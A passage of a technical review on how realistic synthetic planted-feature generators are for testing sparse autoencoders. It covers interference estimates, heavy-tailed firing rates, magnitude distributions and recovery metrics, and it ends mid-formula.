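# The realism of synthetic features in tests of dictionary learning

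## What a planted-feature generator is and what it assumes

A language model turns each token of text (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers, updates that list at each layer, and uses the final list to predict the next token. The list at a given layer is the model's activation for that token. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google that interpretability researchers often study, each activation has 2,304 numbers, so it is a point in 2,304-dimensional space.

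Researchers usually assume that an activation is a sum of feature directions, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. On this view, the model tracks many features, which are properties of the text such as "this is French" or "this token is inside a quotation". Each feature has its own direction in the activation space, and the activation adds up the directions of the features present, each multiplied by how strongly that feature is present. Researchers have not settled what counts as a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, or any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They had the last one in mind when writing the paper, though they conceded that it is slightly circular.

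A space of D dimensions has room for only D mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with D. A network can therefore store more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap somewhat, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, so when one feature is active, others look slightly active too. The interference stays tolerable as long as few features are active at once.

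A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the most common tool for decomposing the sum. It is a small network that researchers train on many activations from one layer. Its encoder multiplies an activation x by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a nonlinear function, which gives a long list of latent activations zⱼ, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂ = Σ zⱼwⱼ + b′, where wⱼ is the direction belonging to latent j and b′ is a constant. Training moves x̂ towards x while keeping the number of active latents low. This objective does not refer to the model's own features, but researchers hope that the best sparse description of the activations is also the one the model uses, in which case each wⱼ would lie along some feature's direction.

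Nobody can check this directly, because nobody has a list of the features a language model uses. Researchers instead use proxies, such as how well x̂ matches x, or whether another language model can describe in words what makes a latent fire. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on real activations with some components frozen at random values or confined close to them. These SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary ones, and 0.69 against 0.72 on a test that uses a few latents to classify text. If directions near random vectors can score that well, a high score is poor evidence that an SAE has found the model's features.

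Synthetic data avoid the problem. The experimenter invents the features, adds them together to make artificial activations, trains an SAE on only those activations, and then compares the features it learned with the invented ones.

### The generator and its settings

Nearly every such program is a version of one equation:

x = Σᵢ cᵢdᵢ + b + ε

Here x is one synthetic activation with D entries, dᵢ is a unit vector giving the direction of true feature i, and cᵢ is the strength of that feature in this sample and is usually zero. The vector b is a constant offset and ε is noise. Superposition means that the number of features, N, is greater than D.

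To turn the equation into a program, the experimenter must choose several properties that nobody knows for a real model. Each feature needs a firing rate, the share of samples on which cᵢ is not zero, and the rates can be equal or very unequal. Each feature also needs a distribution of firing magnitudes, which can be constant or widely spread, and either all positive or of both signs. The experimenter must also decide whether features fire independently, in correlated groups, or under a rule such as "dog" firing only when "animal" does.

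The experimenter can draw the directions at random from the sphere, push them apart by optimisation, or group related ones together. The generator may also have a dense part. The simplest kind is the offset b, which is the same on every sample, but a generator can also include directions that carry a varying signal on most samples. The noise can be absent, equal in all directions, or structured. Most generators draw each sample independently, whereas the tokens of a real text follow one another and share a subject.

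Leaving a term out is also a setting. A program without ε embodies the claim that features account for an activation completely.

The plain generator makes the simplest assumptions. All features fire independently with the same probability p, their directions are random unit vectors, there is no noise, and samples are independent of each other. With 5,000 features and p = 0.0032, an average of 16 features fire per sample. The program draws a magnitude for each feature that fires, multiplies the feature's direction by its magnitude, and adds up the results.

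This recipe is older than language models. Gribonval and Schnass (2009), in *Dictionary Identification*, studied when minimising the sum of absolute coefficients recovers the dictionary, the set of directions behind a collection of signals. They wrote each coefficient as a product ξ·g, where ξ is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and g follows a standard Gaussian distribution. This is called the Bernoulli-Gaussian model, and they chose it for the sake of the proofs. A Laplacian distribution would have suited their criterion more naturally, but it never produces an exact zero, and without exact zeros the true dictionary may not be exactly at a minimum. They picked the Gaussian mainly for simplicity.

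Gribonval and Schnass proved that under this model, a number of samples proportional to K log K, for K directions, is typically enough to make the true dictionary a local minimum, provided the directions do not overlap too much. The proof covers only dictionaries with exactly as many directions as dimensions. They expected that extending it to larger dictionaries and noisy data would be much harder, and they granted that the model may seem "simplistic" because it leaves out noise and samples that are only approximately sparse. SAE research adopted the model for data in superposition, which has many more features than dimensions, so the guarantee does not apply.

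Small changes to the recipe are common. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the Gaussian coefficients but made exactly K features active on every sample, with 16 features, 8 dimensions and K = 3 as the default. In the coin-tossing version, the number of active features varies between samples, and if the average is 16, anything from 10 to 22 is unremarkable. Many generators built for SAEs also use positive coefficients, because a Gaussian coefficient is negative half the time and a latent that can only output zero or a positive number cannot match a negative value.

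In toy models of superposition, researchers plant the coefficients and a network learns the directions. Elhage and colleagues set each feature to zero with probability S and otherwise drew its value uniformly between 0 and 1. Most of their experiments used the same S for all features. They then trained a tiny network to compress the features into fewer dimensions and reconstruct them. With five features of varying importance and two dimensions, the network represented only the two most important when features were always active, four when each was zero 80% of the time, and all five, arranged as a pentagon, at 90%. Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear" what generalises from this to real networks.

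Testing SAEs was a short step from there. Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, from an AI safety company, reported that an SAE recovered nearly all the planted directions in data that had twice as many of them as dimensions, which slightly surprised the researchers. Their generator already included correlated features and firing rates that decayed from one feature to the next.

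### Kinds of SAE, and how to score them

The experiments in this field compare a handful of SAE designs, which differ mainly in how they keep most latents at zero.

- The ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty sets negative latent activations to zero and adds the sum of all latent activations, times a constant, to the training loss.
- TopK keeps the k largest latent activations on each sample and zeroes the rest.
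- BatchTopK applies the same rule to a whole batch at once, so that k is only an average and some samples get more latents than others.
- JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold and zeroes any activation below it.
- Matryoshka SAEs add up the losses of several nested dictionaries (the first few latents, then a larger set, and so on), which pushes general concepts into the early latents.
- Matching Pursuit SAEs pick latents one at a time, each time taking the latent that best fits what is left of the activation and subtracting its contribution.

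The L1 penalty has the known side effect of shrinking the activations that remain nonzero. One reader of the Conjecture post worked out the simplest case, in which an SAE with a single latent has to reproduce the number 2. If the loss is the squared error plus the size of the output, it is lowest when the SAE outputs 1.5.

Explained variance measures reconstruction:

explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

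Explained variance is 1 for an SAE that copies its input activations perfectly and 0 for one that always outputs the average activation. It can be calculated without knowing the true features, so it works on both real and synthetic data. But it can be a misleading guide to whether an SAE has found those features. When Korznikov and colleagues tested recovery of planted features, several SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance while finding fewer than a tenth of the features.

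Recovery scores need the planted directions. The simpler one takes each true feature and looks up its best match among the latents:

recovery of feature i = maxⱼ cos(dᵢ, wⱼ)

The "mean max cosine similarity" of the Conjecture post is the average, over all true features, of each feature's highest cosine similarity to any latent. Another common summary of these similarities is the number of features above some cutoff. The other score, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), pairs latents with true features one to one to maximize total similarity, then averages the absolute cosine over the pairs.

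The best-match score and MCC can disagree. Suppose there are two perpendicular true features, and an SAE has one latent exactly halfway between them and a second latent perpendicular to both. The halfway latent has a cosine of 0.71 with each feature, so the best-match score is 0.71. MCC can match that latent to only one feature, so it averages 0.71 and 0, which gives 0.35. When an SAE has fewer latents than there are true features, MCC leaves out the unmatched features, while the best-match score counts them. Neither score measures whether a latent fires on the right samples. O'Neill and colleagues apply the same matching to both directions and coefficients and call both results MCC, so a value labeled MCC could refer to either.

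A cosine should also be compared with the value expected by chance, which can be much higher in a small generator than in a large one. Among 5,000 random latents in 400 dimensions, the best match for a given feature has a cosine of about 0.18. Among 16 random latents in 8 dimensions, the best match has a cosine of about 0.6.

### How much interference to expect

Take the simplest way of reading a feature, which is to project the activation onto the feature's direction. Ignoring the offset and the noise,

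dᵢ · x = cᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ cⱼ (dᵢ · dⱼ)

The first term is the right answer and the second is interference. The size of the interference depends on the overlaps dᵢ · dⱼ. For random directions, we can rotate the axes so that dᵢ lies along the first one, which makes the overlap equal to the first coordinate of dⱼ. The squared coordinates of a unit vector sum to 1, so by symmetry each averages 1/D. The overlap itself averages zero, also by symmetry, so its standard deviation is 1/√D.

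If k other features are active, the interference is a sum of k such terms, each multiplied by a magnitude. The terms are as likely to be negative as positive and partly cancel, so they build up in the manner of a random walk, as *Some costs of superposition* has it. Variances add, which gives k·c²/D for a typical (root-mean-square) magnitude c, and therefore

standard deviation of the error ≈ c·√(k/D)

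*Some costs of superposition* originally used a larger figure for the typical overlap, which grew with the number of features. That figure came from a worst-case bound, and a commenter corrected it to 1/√D.

The plain generator above has 5,000 features in 400 dimensions, with 16 active at a time, all with magnitude 1. The error in each feature's reading has a standard deviation of √(16/400) = 0.2, so readings are about 1 ± 0.2 for active features and 0 ± 0.2 for inactive ones. With a cutoff of 0.5, an inactive feature is mistaken for an active one about 0.6% of the time. Because nearly 5,000 features are inactive, this produces about 31 false alarms per sample, alongside the 16 real features. Raising the cutoff to 0.7 reduces the false alarms to about one per sample, but also misses about one real feature. With 1,600 dimensions instead of 400, the error halves, and a cutoff of 0.5 gives one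 false alarm in roughly 700 samples.

This is why small generators can be misleading. All of these mistakes occur even when the true directions are known, and an SAE also has to learn the directions. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) treats mistakes on inactive features separately from mistakes on active ones, because an inactive feature receives interference from every active feature, while an active one receives it only from the other active features. Noise makes both kinds of mistake more likely. If ε has standard deviation s in every direction, the variance of the reading rises by s², so less interference is tolerable.

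The estimate depends on the plain generator's assumptions, though. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart. When one is active with value t, the readouts for the other two are −t/2. A ReLU sets these negative values to zero, so recovery is exact despite heavy overlap. When two are active with equal strength, the readout for each is half its true value. Correlation between features also matters. According to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), interference behaves like unstructured noise when features are sparse and weakly correlated, but a network can arrange correlated features so that their overlap reinforces the signal. A generator that chooses directions at random rules out this kind of arrangement.

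### Two meanings of "realistic"

People who call a generator realistic can mean that its output resembles real activations, or that conclusions about methods carry over from it to language models. Resemblance does not guarantee that conclusions carry over, because a generator that matches a dozen measured statistics might still lack the property that makes real SAEs fail. Even a crude generator might rank SAE designs correctly.

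The interference estimate, √(k/D), gives a rough first check of how closely a generator resembles a real model. It is 0.61 for the smallest toy, with 3 active features in 8 dimensions, and 0.21 for SynthSAEBench-16k, a large generator that combines several of the properties above. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with between 80 and 320 active latents. If those counts matched the true number of active features, the ratio would lie between 0.19 and 0.37. That assumption is doubtful, because the experimenter sets the count. Still, on this measure, the smallest toy appears to have more interference than the real model.

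In another check, Conjecture's researchers trained SAEs of many sizes on planted data and on a small language model, and compared plots of dead latents, training loss and agreement between dictionaries. The plots differed too much for them to tell which settings would recover the language model's features. The possible causes they listed included background noise, features whose direction varies from sample to sample, too little superposition in the toy data, and the wrong correlations or firing rates. In a later comment, one of the researchers strongly suspected that the SAEs on the language model had not trained for long enough. A mismatch of this kind therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the generator is unrealistic.

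For the second meaning, *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) offers a lower-bound argument that if an SAE fails where features are linear directions by construction, it is unlikely to work on a real model, where they may not be. This argument is good only if the generator is no harder than a real model in the respects that matter. A method that works well in practice might fail on a generator that has too much interference or lacks some regularity that an SAE could exploit in a real model. An SAE's success on synthetic data also shows little about how it would do on real models.

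Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also note that several known behaviours of language-model SAEs reappear in their synthetic data. That is better evidence, but only for behaviours researchers already knew about. A stricter test would compare a synthetic finding with a separate measurement on a language model. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, did something close to this for one benchmark score, Spurious Correlation Removal, which measures how far deleting chosen latents removes a bias from a classifier. On synthetic data, better SAEs tended to score lower when the test deleted many latents. On Gemma-2-2B, with a similarly large number deleted, the score fell as the SAEs trained for longer, which is consistent with the synthetic result.

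Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they do not know how to set the number of features, the correlations, the depth of the hierarchy or the degree of superposition, because nobody has measured these for the true features of a language model. An experimenter can still vary one setting at a time and see whether the conclusion about a method changes. If it does, the result depends on a fact about language models that is still unknown.

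## Heavy-tailed feature frequencies: the 3,200-feature recovery test

In the plain generator, every feature fires equally often. Real features almost certainly fire at different rates, since a language model processes many more tokens inside quotation marks than tokens about lighthouse maintenance. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether this matters by running the same generator with equal firing rates and then with very unequal ones.

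Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random unit vectors in 100 dimensions to serve as the true features. Earlier synthetic tests typically had about two features per dimension, but they chose 32 because SAEs for language models often have 32 or more latents per dimension. Each feature fired independently with its own probability pᵢ, and its strength came from a log-normal distribution, so it was always positive, with a median of 1. The generator added no noise or offset.

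In the constant setting, every feature had the same firing probability, pᵢ = 0.00625. In the variable setting, each pᵢ was drawn from a log-uniform distribution between 10^-5.5 and 10^-1.2, so a rate between 0.01% and 0.1% was as likely as one between 0.1% and 1%. The most common features fired on about one sample in 16, and the rarest on about one in 300,000. Both settings averaged about 20 active features per sample. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, which matched the true number of features and the average number active per sample.

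With equal rates, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK, for example, had a latent with a cosine above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features. With unequal rates, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK's recovery fell to 43%, and the other three recovered 7–9%. Nearly all the features they found were among the most frequent, though Matryoshka found a few more in the middle of the range and missed some of the most common ones.

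The heavy tail therefore hurt TopK, but the other three designs did slightly better with it than without it.

### What the tail explains

Under a log-uniform distribution, every tenfold range of firing rates contains the same number of features, but each range accounts for ten times as many firings as the one below it.

| Firing rate | Share of features | Share of firings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.63% to 6.3% | 23% | 90% |
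| 0.063% to 0.63% | 23% | 9% |
| 0.0063% to 0.063% | 23% | 0.9% |
| 0.0003% to 0.0063% | 30% | 0.1% |

These shares of firings are very nearly shares of variance, because the features fire independently and draw their magnitudes from the same distribution. An SAE that reproduced the top band perfectly and ignored everything else would explain about 90% of the variance with 23% of the features. The bottom band has more features than any other, but an SAE that missed only that band would leave about a thousandth of the variance unexplained.

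An SAE also gets few chances to learn a rare feature. In a million samples, the most common feature fires about 63,000 times and the rarest about three times. Longer training would raise both counts but would not change the rare feature's tiny share of the loss.

TopK's result fits this account. If the 43% of features it recovered were the most frequent ones, they would account for 98.6% of all firings, and the rarest of them would fire on about one sample in 1,100. But TopK explained only 71% of the variance. Most of its error must then come from activating the wrong features, or activating them at the wrong strength, rather than from the features it never learned.

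In the other three designs, the most frequent 7–9% of features supply 50–59% of the firings, so they can't alone account for an explained variance of 71%. The rest has to come from latents that match no true feature, or from well-aligned latents that fire when their feature is absent.

These three designs have a problem unrelated to the tail. They found almost nothing in the constant setting, where every feature fires on one sample in 160, which is far from rare. When rates varied, the features they found probably fired at least four times that often.

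### What crowding explains

The generator's features are so crowded that they interfere heavily with one another. The interference in reading one feature is an estimated √(k/D) = √(20/100), or about 0.45 of a typical feature's magnitude. Even if an SAE had all the true directions and read each feature by projection, only about 7 of the 20 largest readings would belong to active features, assuming every active feature had magnitude 1.

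Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, gives a second way to judge the test's difficulty. O'Neill and colleagues explain that identifying K active features out of N takes on the order of K·log(N/K) dimensions, even when the directions are known. For 20 features out of 3,200, this is about 101 (with natural logarithms), and the generator has 100 dimensions. An SAE that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B had 73,728 latents with 160 active. If the model's true features had the same counts, the figure would be about 980, well below the model's 2,304 dimensions. The rule omits a constant factor, so it doesn't set a sharp limit, but it suggests that the generator may be harder than the real model in this respect. That casts doubt on the claim by Korznikov and colleagues that more realism would only add difficulty.

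Crowding also makes it easy to reconstruct activations from the wrong directions. Among 3,200 random directions unrelated to the true ones, the best match for a given activation has a cosine of about 0.35, so subtracting its contribution removes about 12% of the activation's squared length. If each further step removed the same fraction of what was left, 20 steps would remove roughly 90%. An SAE would do worse than this step-by-step search because its encoder has to select all its latents in a single pass. Even so, in a space this small, an explained variance of 0.67 is weak evidence that an SAE has found any of the true directions.

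Crowding probably also worsens recovery of the rarest features. By the same estimate, a latent aligned with a very rare feature would reach the top 20 through interference alone on about 0.4% of samples. If the feature fires once in 100,000 samples, the latent would have about 400 false activations for each real one, and training would adjust it mostly to fit the false ones.

Still, TopK's near-perfect score at equal rates shows that the data contain enough information to identify the features. Interference can ruin any single reading, but it varies between samples and mostly averages out over many of them. So crowding alone can't explain why the other three designs failed, since they were trained on data from the same generator.

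Korznikov and colleagues credit TopK's hard limit on active latents, which they think leaves training less room to settle on an alternative representation. This is plausible but a little surprising, because BatchTopK seems better suited to the data. The number of active features varies between samples with a standard deviation of about 4.5, and BatchTopK, unlike TopK, can accommodate that variation.

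### Does TopK's advantage carry over?

TopK also came first when Korznikov and colleagues reran the test on SynthSAEBench. But on Gemma-2-2B, TopK SAEs with frozen random components scored nearly as well as a fully trained one. The same was true of the other designs. The team concluded that TopK's superior recovery was an artefact of the simplified synthetic setup.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. If these scores don't distinguish a good SAE from a nearly random one, as the researchers argue, then the scores also don't show that TopK failed to find the model's features.

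Agreement between training runs is a somewhat better check. An SAE that recovers the true features should learn the same ones from any random starting point. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trained SAEs of seven designs several times each on Pythia-160M, a small open language model. They measured agreement as the MCC between the dictionaries from different runs. Agreement was highest for TopK and BatchTopK, with TopK at about 0.80.

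The same researchers ran a small synthetic test with 16 features in 8 dimensions, where TopK reached a recovery of 0.97 and an SAE with an L1 penalty reached 0.63. On this evidence, TopK's lead over the L1 SAE also appears in a real model, but the large gap between TopK and BatchTopK in the 3,200-feature test does not.

### Other generators with unequal rates

In an appendix, O'Neill and colleagues changed their 16-feature generator so that selection followed Zipf's law, under which the feature of rank r gets a weight proportional to 1/r. The common features also received larger magnitudes. The effect depended on what the method had to learn:

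| What the method is given | MCC with equal features | MCC with Zipf's law |
|---|---|---|
| The true coefficients, as training targets | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| The true directions | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Neither | 0.7–0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |

The values are approximate, and the first two rows give the best scores any method reached. Scores in those rows probably improve because a skewed distribution makes it easier to guess which features are active. The skew lowers scores when a method also has to discover the directions.

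This resembles the drop in TopK's recovery, but rarity is probably not the cause. With 3 of 16 features active on every sample, even the least likely feature should appear on roughly 7% of samples, about as often as the most common feature in the 3,200-feature test. The low-ranked features were also weak, so the drop may be due more to their magnitudes than to their frequencies. The ranking of methods stayed the same in the last row. Sparse coding, which solves a separate optimisation problem for each sample, was still ahead of the SAE.

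*Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (Marks, Paren and colleagues, 2024) used exponential decay, with each feature's weight 0.99 times the previous one. With 512 features in 256 dimensions, the first feature has about 170 times the weight of the last. The log-uniform distribution has nearly the same shape, because 3,200 log-uniform rates sorted from highest to lowest also shrink by a roughly constant factor (about 0.997) at each step.

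However, the feature frequencies in Marks and colleagues' generator are less skewed than they appear. The generator divides the features into 12 groups of consecutive features and uses the decaying weights to draw active features from within a group. If it chooses all groups equally often, as the description suggests, the weights only affect relative frequencies within each group, where the weights differ by a factor of about 1.5. The groups, which were added to create correlations, would then remove most of the intended difference in frequency.

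Song and colleagues also grouped their features, but made some groups more frequent than others. They planted 800 features in 10 clusters of 80, picked a cluster for each sample according to Zipf's law, and activated 8 features from it. The SAE had only 80 latents. The number of latents that matched a cluster grew roughly as the cluster's frequency to the power 1.4. The most common cluster appeared in 34% of the samples but matched about 47% of the latents, or about 38 latents for its 80 features, while the rarest cluster matched one or two. Recovery was better in the more frequent clusters.

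Here the SAE had too few latents, and they represented common features. The SAEs in the 3,200-feature test had enough latents for every feature and still missed the rare ones, so a larger dictionary may not be enough to recover them.

### How uneven are real frequencies?

The oldest evidence for heavy tails is that an English word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1/(r + 2.7), where r is its rank. Song and colleagues found the same long tail in a million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text used to train language models. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) already cited Zipf's law and used rates proportional to r^-1.1 for its synthetic features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give power laws in natural data as the reason for their Zipfian default.

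However, the step from words to features is an analogy. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) suggests that because words are the units of sentences and features are the units of a model's computation, a similar mechanism might shape both. A feature that tracks a single word must be as frequent as that word, but the frequency of a feature like "this is French" can't be read directly from word counts.

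The same work tests feature frequencies indirectly, using SAEs in which each latent has a preset quota of tokens it may fire on. Zipf-distributed quotas beat equal ones by more than 10% on "loss recovered", a measure of how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's output replaces the real activations. This is good evidence against equal frequencies, but it doesn't establish that Zipf's law is the right alternative.

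Researchers can also count how often trained latents fire. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which introduced a large public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, reports these counts over 20,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens for SAEs with between 16,000 and 524,000 latents. Most latents fired less often in the wider SAEs, but a small cluster fired extremely often at every width. Korznikov and colleagues cite this work to justify their variable setting.

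Some of that shift towards rarer latents comes from the increase in width alone. The average firing rate equals L0 divided by the number of latents, so with L0 near 50 it has to fall from about 0.3% to about 0.01% over this range of widths, whatever features the model has. The histogram is evidence that rates are unequal, but we can't tell from it how rare the rarest features are.

*Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) fitted curves to the firing rates of latents in three TopK SAEs on 100,000 new tokens. Rates in the middle of the range followed a power law in rank with exponents between −1.00 and −1.20, close to Zipf's law. Rates fell faster among the least-used latents. The lowest rates are hard to measure with this sample, since a latent with a rate of 10^-5 would fire only once on average.

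Rare features fire less often under the log-uniform distribution than under Zipf's law. Among 3,200 features, the less frequent half gets about 8% of the firings under Zipf's law but 0.7% under the log-uniform distribution. With 20 features active on average, the rarest feature under Zipf's law would fire at least once in every 1,400 samples or so, which is close to the rate below which TopK seems to stop recovering features. TopK might therefore have scored well above 43% with Zipfian rates, although measured frequencies drop more steeply in the tail, which is a reason to keep some much rarer features in the test.

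All these measurements describe latents, which may fire more or less often than the features they stand for.

### Do SAEs miss rare features in real models?

Song and colleagues broke down the agreement between two TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M by how often the latents fired:

| Firings per million tokens | Number of latents | Average cosine between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
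| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

The middle band has 62% of the latents, and the two outer bands have about 1% between them. A log-uniform distribution across the five bands would put 20% in each, because they are equally wide on a logarithmic scale. A generator that copied these latents' frequencies would give most of its features moderate rates and far fewer of them very high or very low rates.

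Rarer latents match less closely between runs, as the synthetic results predict, but the decline is gradual. In the 3,200-feature test, TopK seemed to stop recovering features below about 900 firings per million samples. Most of the middle band lies below that rate, yet the band's latents still have an average cosine of 0.84 between runs.

Agreement doesn't guarantee that a latent is right, however. In their synthetic data, Marks and colleagues found clusters of about 5 to 15 latents per SAE that were similar across runs but matched no planted feature. These latents were much less likely to fire than the others. The table also covers only features for which an SAE has formed a latent, so a rare feature that both runs missed would not appear in it.

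*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) analyses this kind of omission mathematically. Suppose feature frequencies follow a power law, pᵢ ∝ i^-(1+α), and the error on a feature falls as n^-β when n latents represent it. The best allocation of N latents gives more to frequent features and none to features rarer than some "last discovered feature". If β is smaller than α, the number of discovered features grows as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), slower than N. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, doubling the number of latents would add only 68% more features. This only applies if features keep benefiting from extra latents, as one that fills several dimensions might, whereas a feature that is a single direction needs only one latent.

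Direct evidence of a missed concept requires data in which people have labelled the concept. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) gives one example from labelled bird photographs, in which very few of the birds have purple underparts. The researchers found the latent that best matched this label and retrieved four images for it, but none showed a bird with purple underparts. They think the concept was too rare to give the SAE enough training signal to form a dedicated latent. This is a single case from image data, but unlike the latent counts, it starts from a concept known to be in the data.

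## Feature magnitudes: how strongly planted features fire

In the 3,200-feature test, every feature drew its magnitudes from the same distribution, so its importance to the SAE depended only on how often it fired. In general, importance depends on strength as well. A feature that fires with a small probability p adds about

p × E[m²]

to the variance of the activations, where m is its magnitude when active. A feature that fires on one token in 10,000 with magnitude 10 adds 0.01, ten times as much as one that fires on one token in 1,000 with magnitude 1. An SAE trained to reconstruct the activations therefore gains more from learning the rarer feature.

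This makes the result of Korznikov and colleagues ambiguous. Their SAEs recovered the most frequent features, which also added the most variance, so we can't tell whether frequency or variance determined which features were recovered. A test could separate the two by giving rarer features larger magnitudes. For all 3,200 features to add equal variance, the rarest would have to fire about 140 times as strongly as the most common. That is probably too extreme, but the linear representation hypothesis doesn't require features to have similar magnitudes.

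### The rules in use

O'Neill and colleagues draw each active coefficient from a standard Gaussian distribution, so half of them are negative. Korznikov and colleagues use a log-normal distribution with a median of 1 and a spread of 0.25. In SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use a rectified Gaussian, which replaces any negative draw with zero. Each feature has its own mean, from 5.0 for the most frequent to 4.0 for the rarest, and its own standard deviation, which averages about 0.6. The toy models of superposition use a uniform distribution.

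| Magnitude rule | Range of the middle 95% of firings | Firings below a quarter of the typical magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian | −1.96 to 1.96 | 20% |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.03 to 0.98 | 14% |
| Log-normal, spread 0.25 | 0.61 to 1.63 | almost none |
| Rectified Gaussian, mean 4.5, standard deviation 0.5 | 3.5 to 5.5 | almost none |

"Typical" here means the root-mean-square magnitude. The range in the log-normal row is calculated with 0.25 as the standard deviation of the logarithm. If 0.25 is the variance instead, the range widens to about 0.38 to 2.7.

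Under the first two rules, many firings are very weak, while under the last two, a feature is either off or on at close to its usual strength. Magnitudes in SynthSAEBench vary somewhat more than the table suggests, because the benchmark also scales a child feature's magnitude by the strength of its parent. But magnitude still has little effect on which features matter most. The most frequent feature's squared mean magnitude is only about 1.6 times that of the rarest, whereas their base firing rates differ by a factor of 800.

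Activations in SynthSAEBench have an average length of 28, which matches a layer of Pythia-160M. This gives their overall scale some empirical support, but many combinations of feature magnitude and feature count would produce the same length. Ignoring overlaps, 34 active features with magnitude 4.5 give a length of about 26, and so do 136 features with half that magnitude.

### Negative coefficients

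Standard SAE latents can't be negative, so representing both signs of a feature takes two latents instead of one, pointing in opposite directions.

The effect on the scores depends on whether they compare directions or coefficients. The MCC for directions ignores sign, so a latent that covers only the positive half of a feature can still get a perfect score. The MCC that O'Neill and colleagues calculate for coefficients is lower for such a latent. With 3 of 16 features active, a latent that reproduces every positive firing exactly and outputs zero the rest of the time has a correlation of only about 0.73 with the true coefficient.

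Sparse coding beat the SAE by more than 10% on this score when both had to learn the directions. O'Neill and colleagues attribute such gaps to the SAE's simple encoder. But the objective they give for sparse coding allows negative coefficients, so part of sparse coding's lead may come from being able to use them. Repeating the test with positive coefficients would show how much.

### Weak firings and interference

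Weak firings are hard to detect because interference can produce readings of the same size. How much this matters depends on the magnitude rule. In the plain generator with 5,000 features in 400 dimensions, a cutoff of 0.7 keeps false alarms to about one per sample.

If every active feature has magnitude 1, that cutoff misses about 7% of firings. It misses about 16% if the magnitudes are log-normal and about half if they are the absolute values of standard Gaussian draws, even though the directions, number of features and firing rates are the same in each case. Missing half of all firings might look like a failure of the SAE when the cause is the choice of magnitude distribution.

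Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested the effect of magnitude spread by giving every feature in SynthSAEBench the same standard deviation, varying it from 0.5 to 10, and training each SAE design with an L0 of 25. They measured how well each latent detected its best-matching feature using the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present) with recall (the share of the feature's firings on which the latent fires).

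At high standard deviations, F1 and explained variance fell for every SAE, but MCC rose. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a wide spread makes directions easier to learn because some firings are very strong, but also creates more weak firings that an SAE can't distinguish from interference. They don't know why the SAE with an L1 penalty had the best MCC in this range.

### What else changed in the ablation

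Raising the standard deviation of a rectified Gaussian also creates zeros. With a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 10, about 33% of draws are negative. The generator sets these to zero, so the feature counts as firing but adds nothing to the activation.

How much F1 falls depends on how the benchmark labels features as firing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso define a feature as firing when its on/off indicator is 1, and the generator sets that indicator before it draws a magnitude. Taken literally, this definition would limit recall to about 0.67 and F1 to about 0.81, even for a perfect latent.

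The code probably doesn't apply the definition so literally. The generator also sets the indicators before it silences children whose parents are inactive. If the labels ignored that step, simple classifiers trained on the default activations could not have reached the average recall of 0.97 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report. Labels based on the final coefficients would avoid the limit on F1.

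Even then, the firing rates would change. A feature with no parent would lose a third of its firings, and a child would lose more, because it also can't fire when its parent's strength is zero. Features at the fourth and deepest level would keep only about a fifth of their firings. The average number of active features would fall from 34 to roughly 23 or fewer, while the SAEs would still activate 25 latents. The extra latents could cause false positives and lower F1 for a reason unrelated to weak firings.

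The average strength changes too, and the mean squared magnitude rises nearly fivefold, which roughly doubles the interference. If we ignore the hierarchy, about a quarter of the remaining firings are weaker than two standard deviations of interference, compared with almost none at the default setting. So Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's explanation is probably at least partly right, but the drop in F1 doesn't measure the effect of spread alone.

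Results at the lower end of the range are less confounded, since a standard deviation of 2 turns only about 1% of firings into zeros. A better experiment would widen a log-normal distribution while holding the firing rates and mean squared magnitude fixed.

The L1 result may have something to do with how the penalty treats weak activations. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) gives a formula from Wright and Sharkey, who found that an L1 penalty lowers a true activation g to

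g − cd/2

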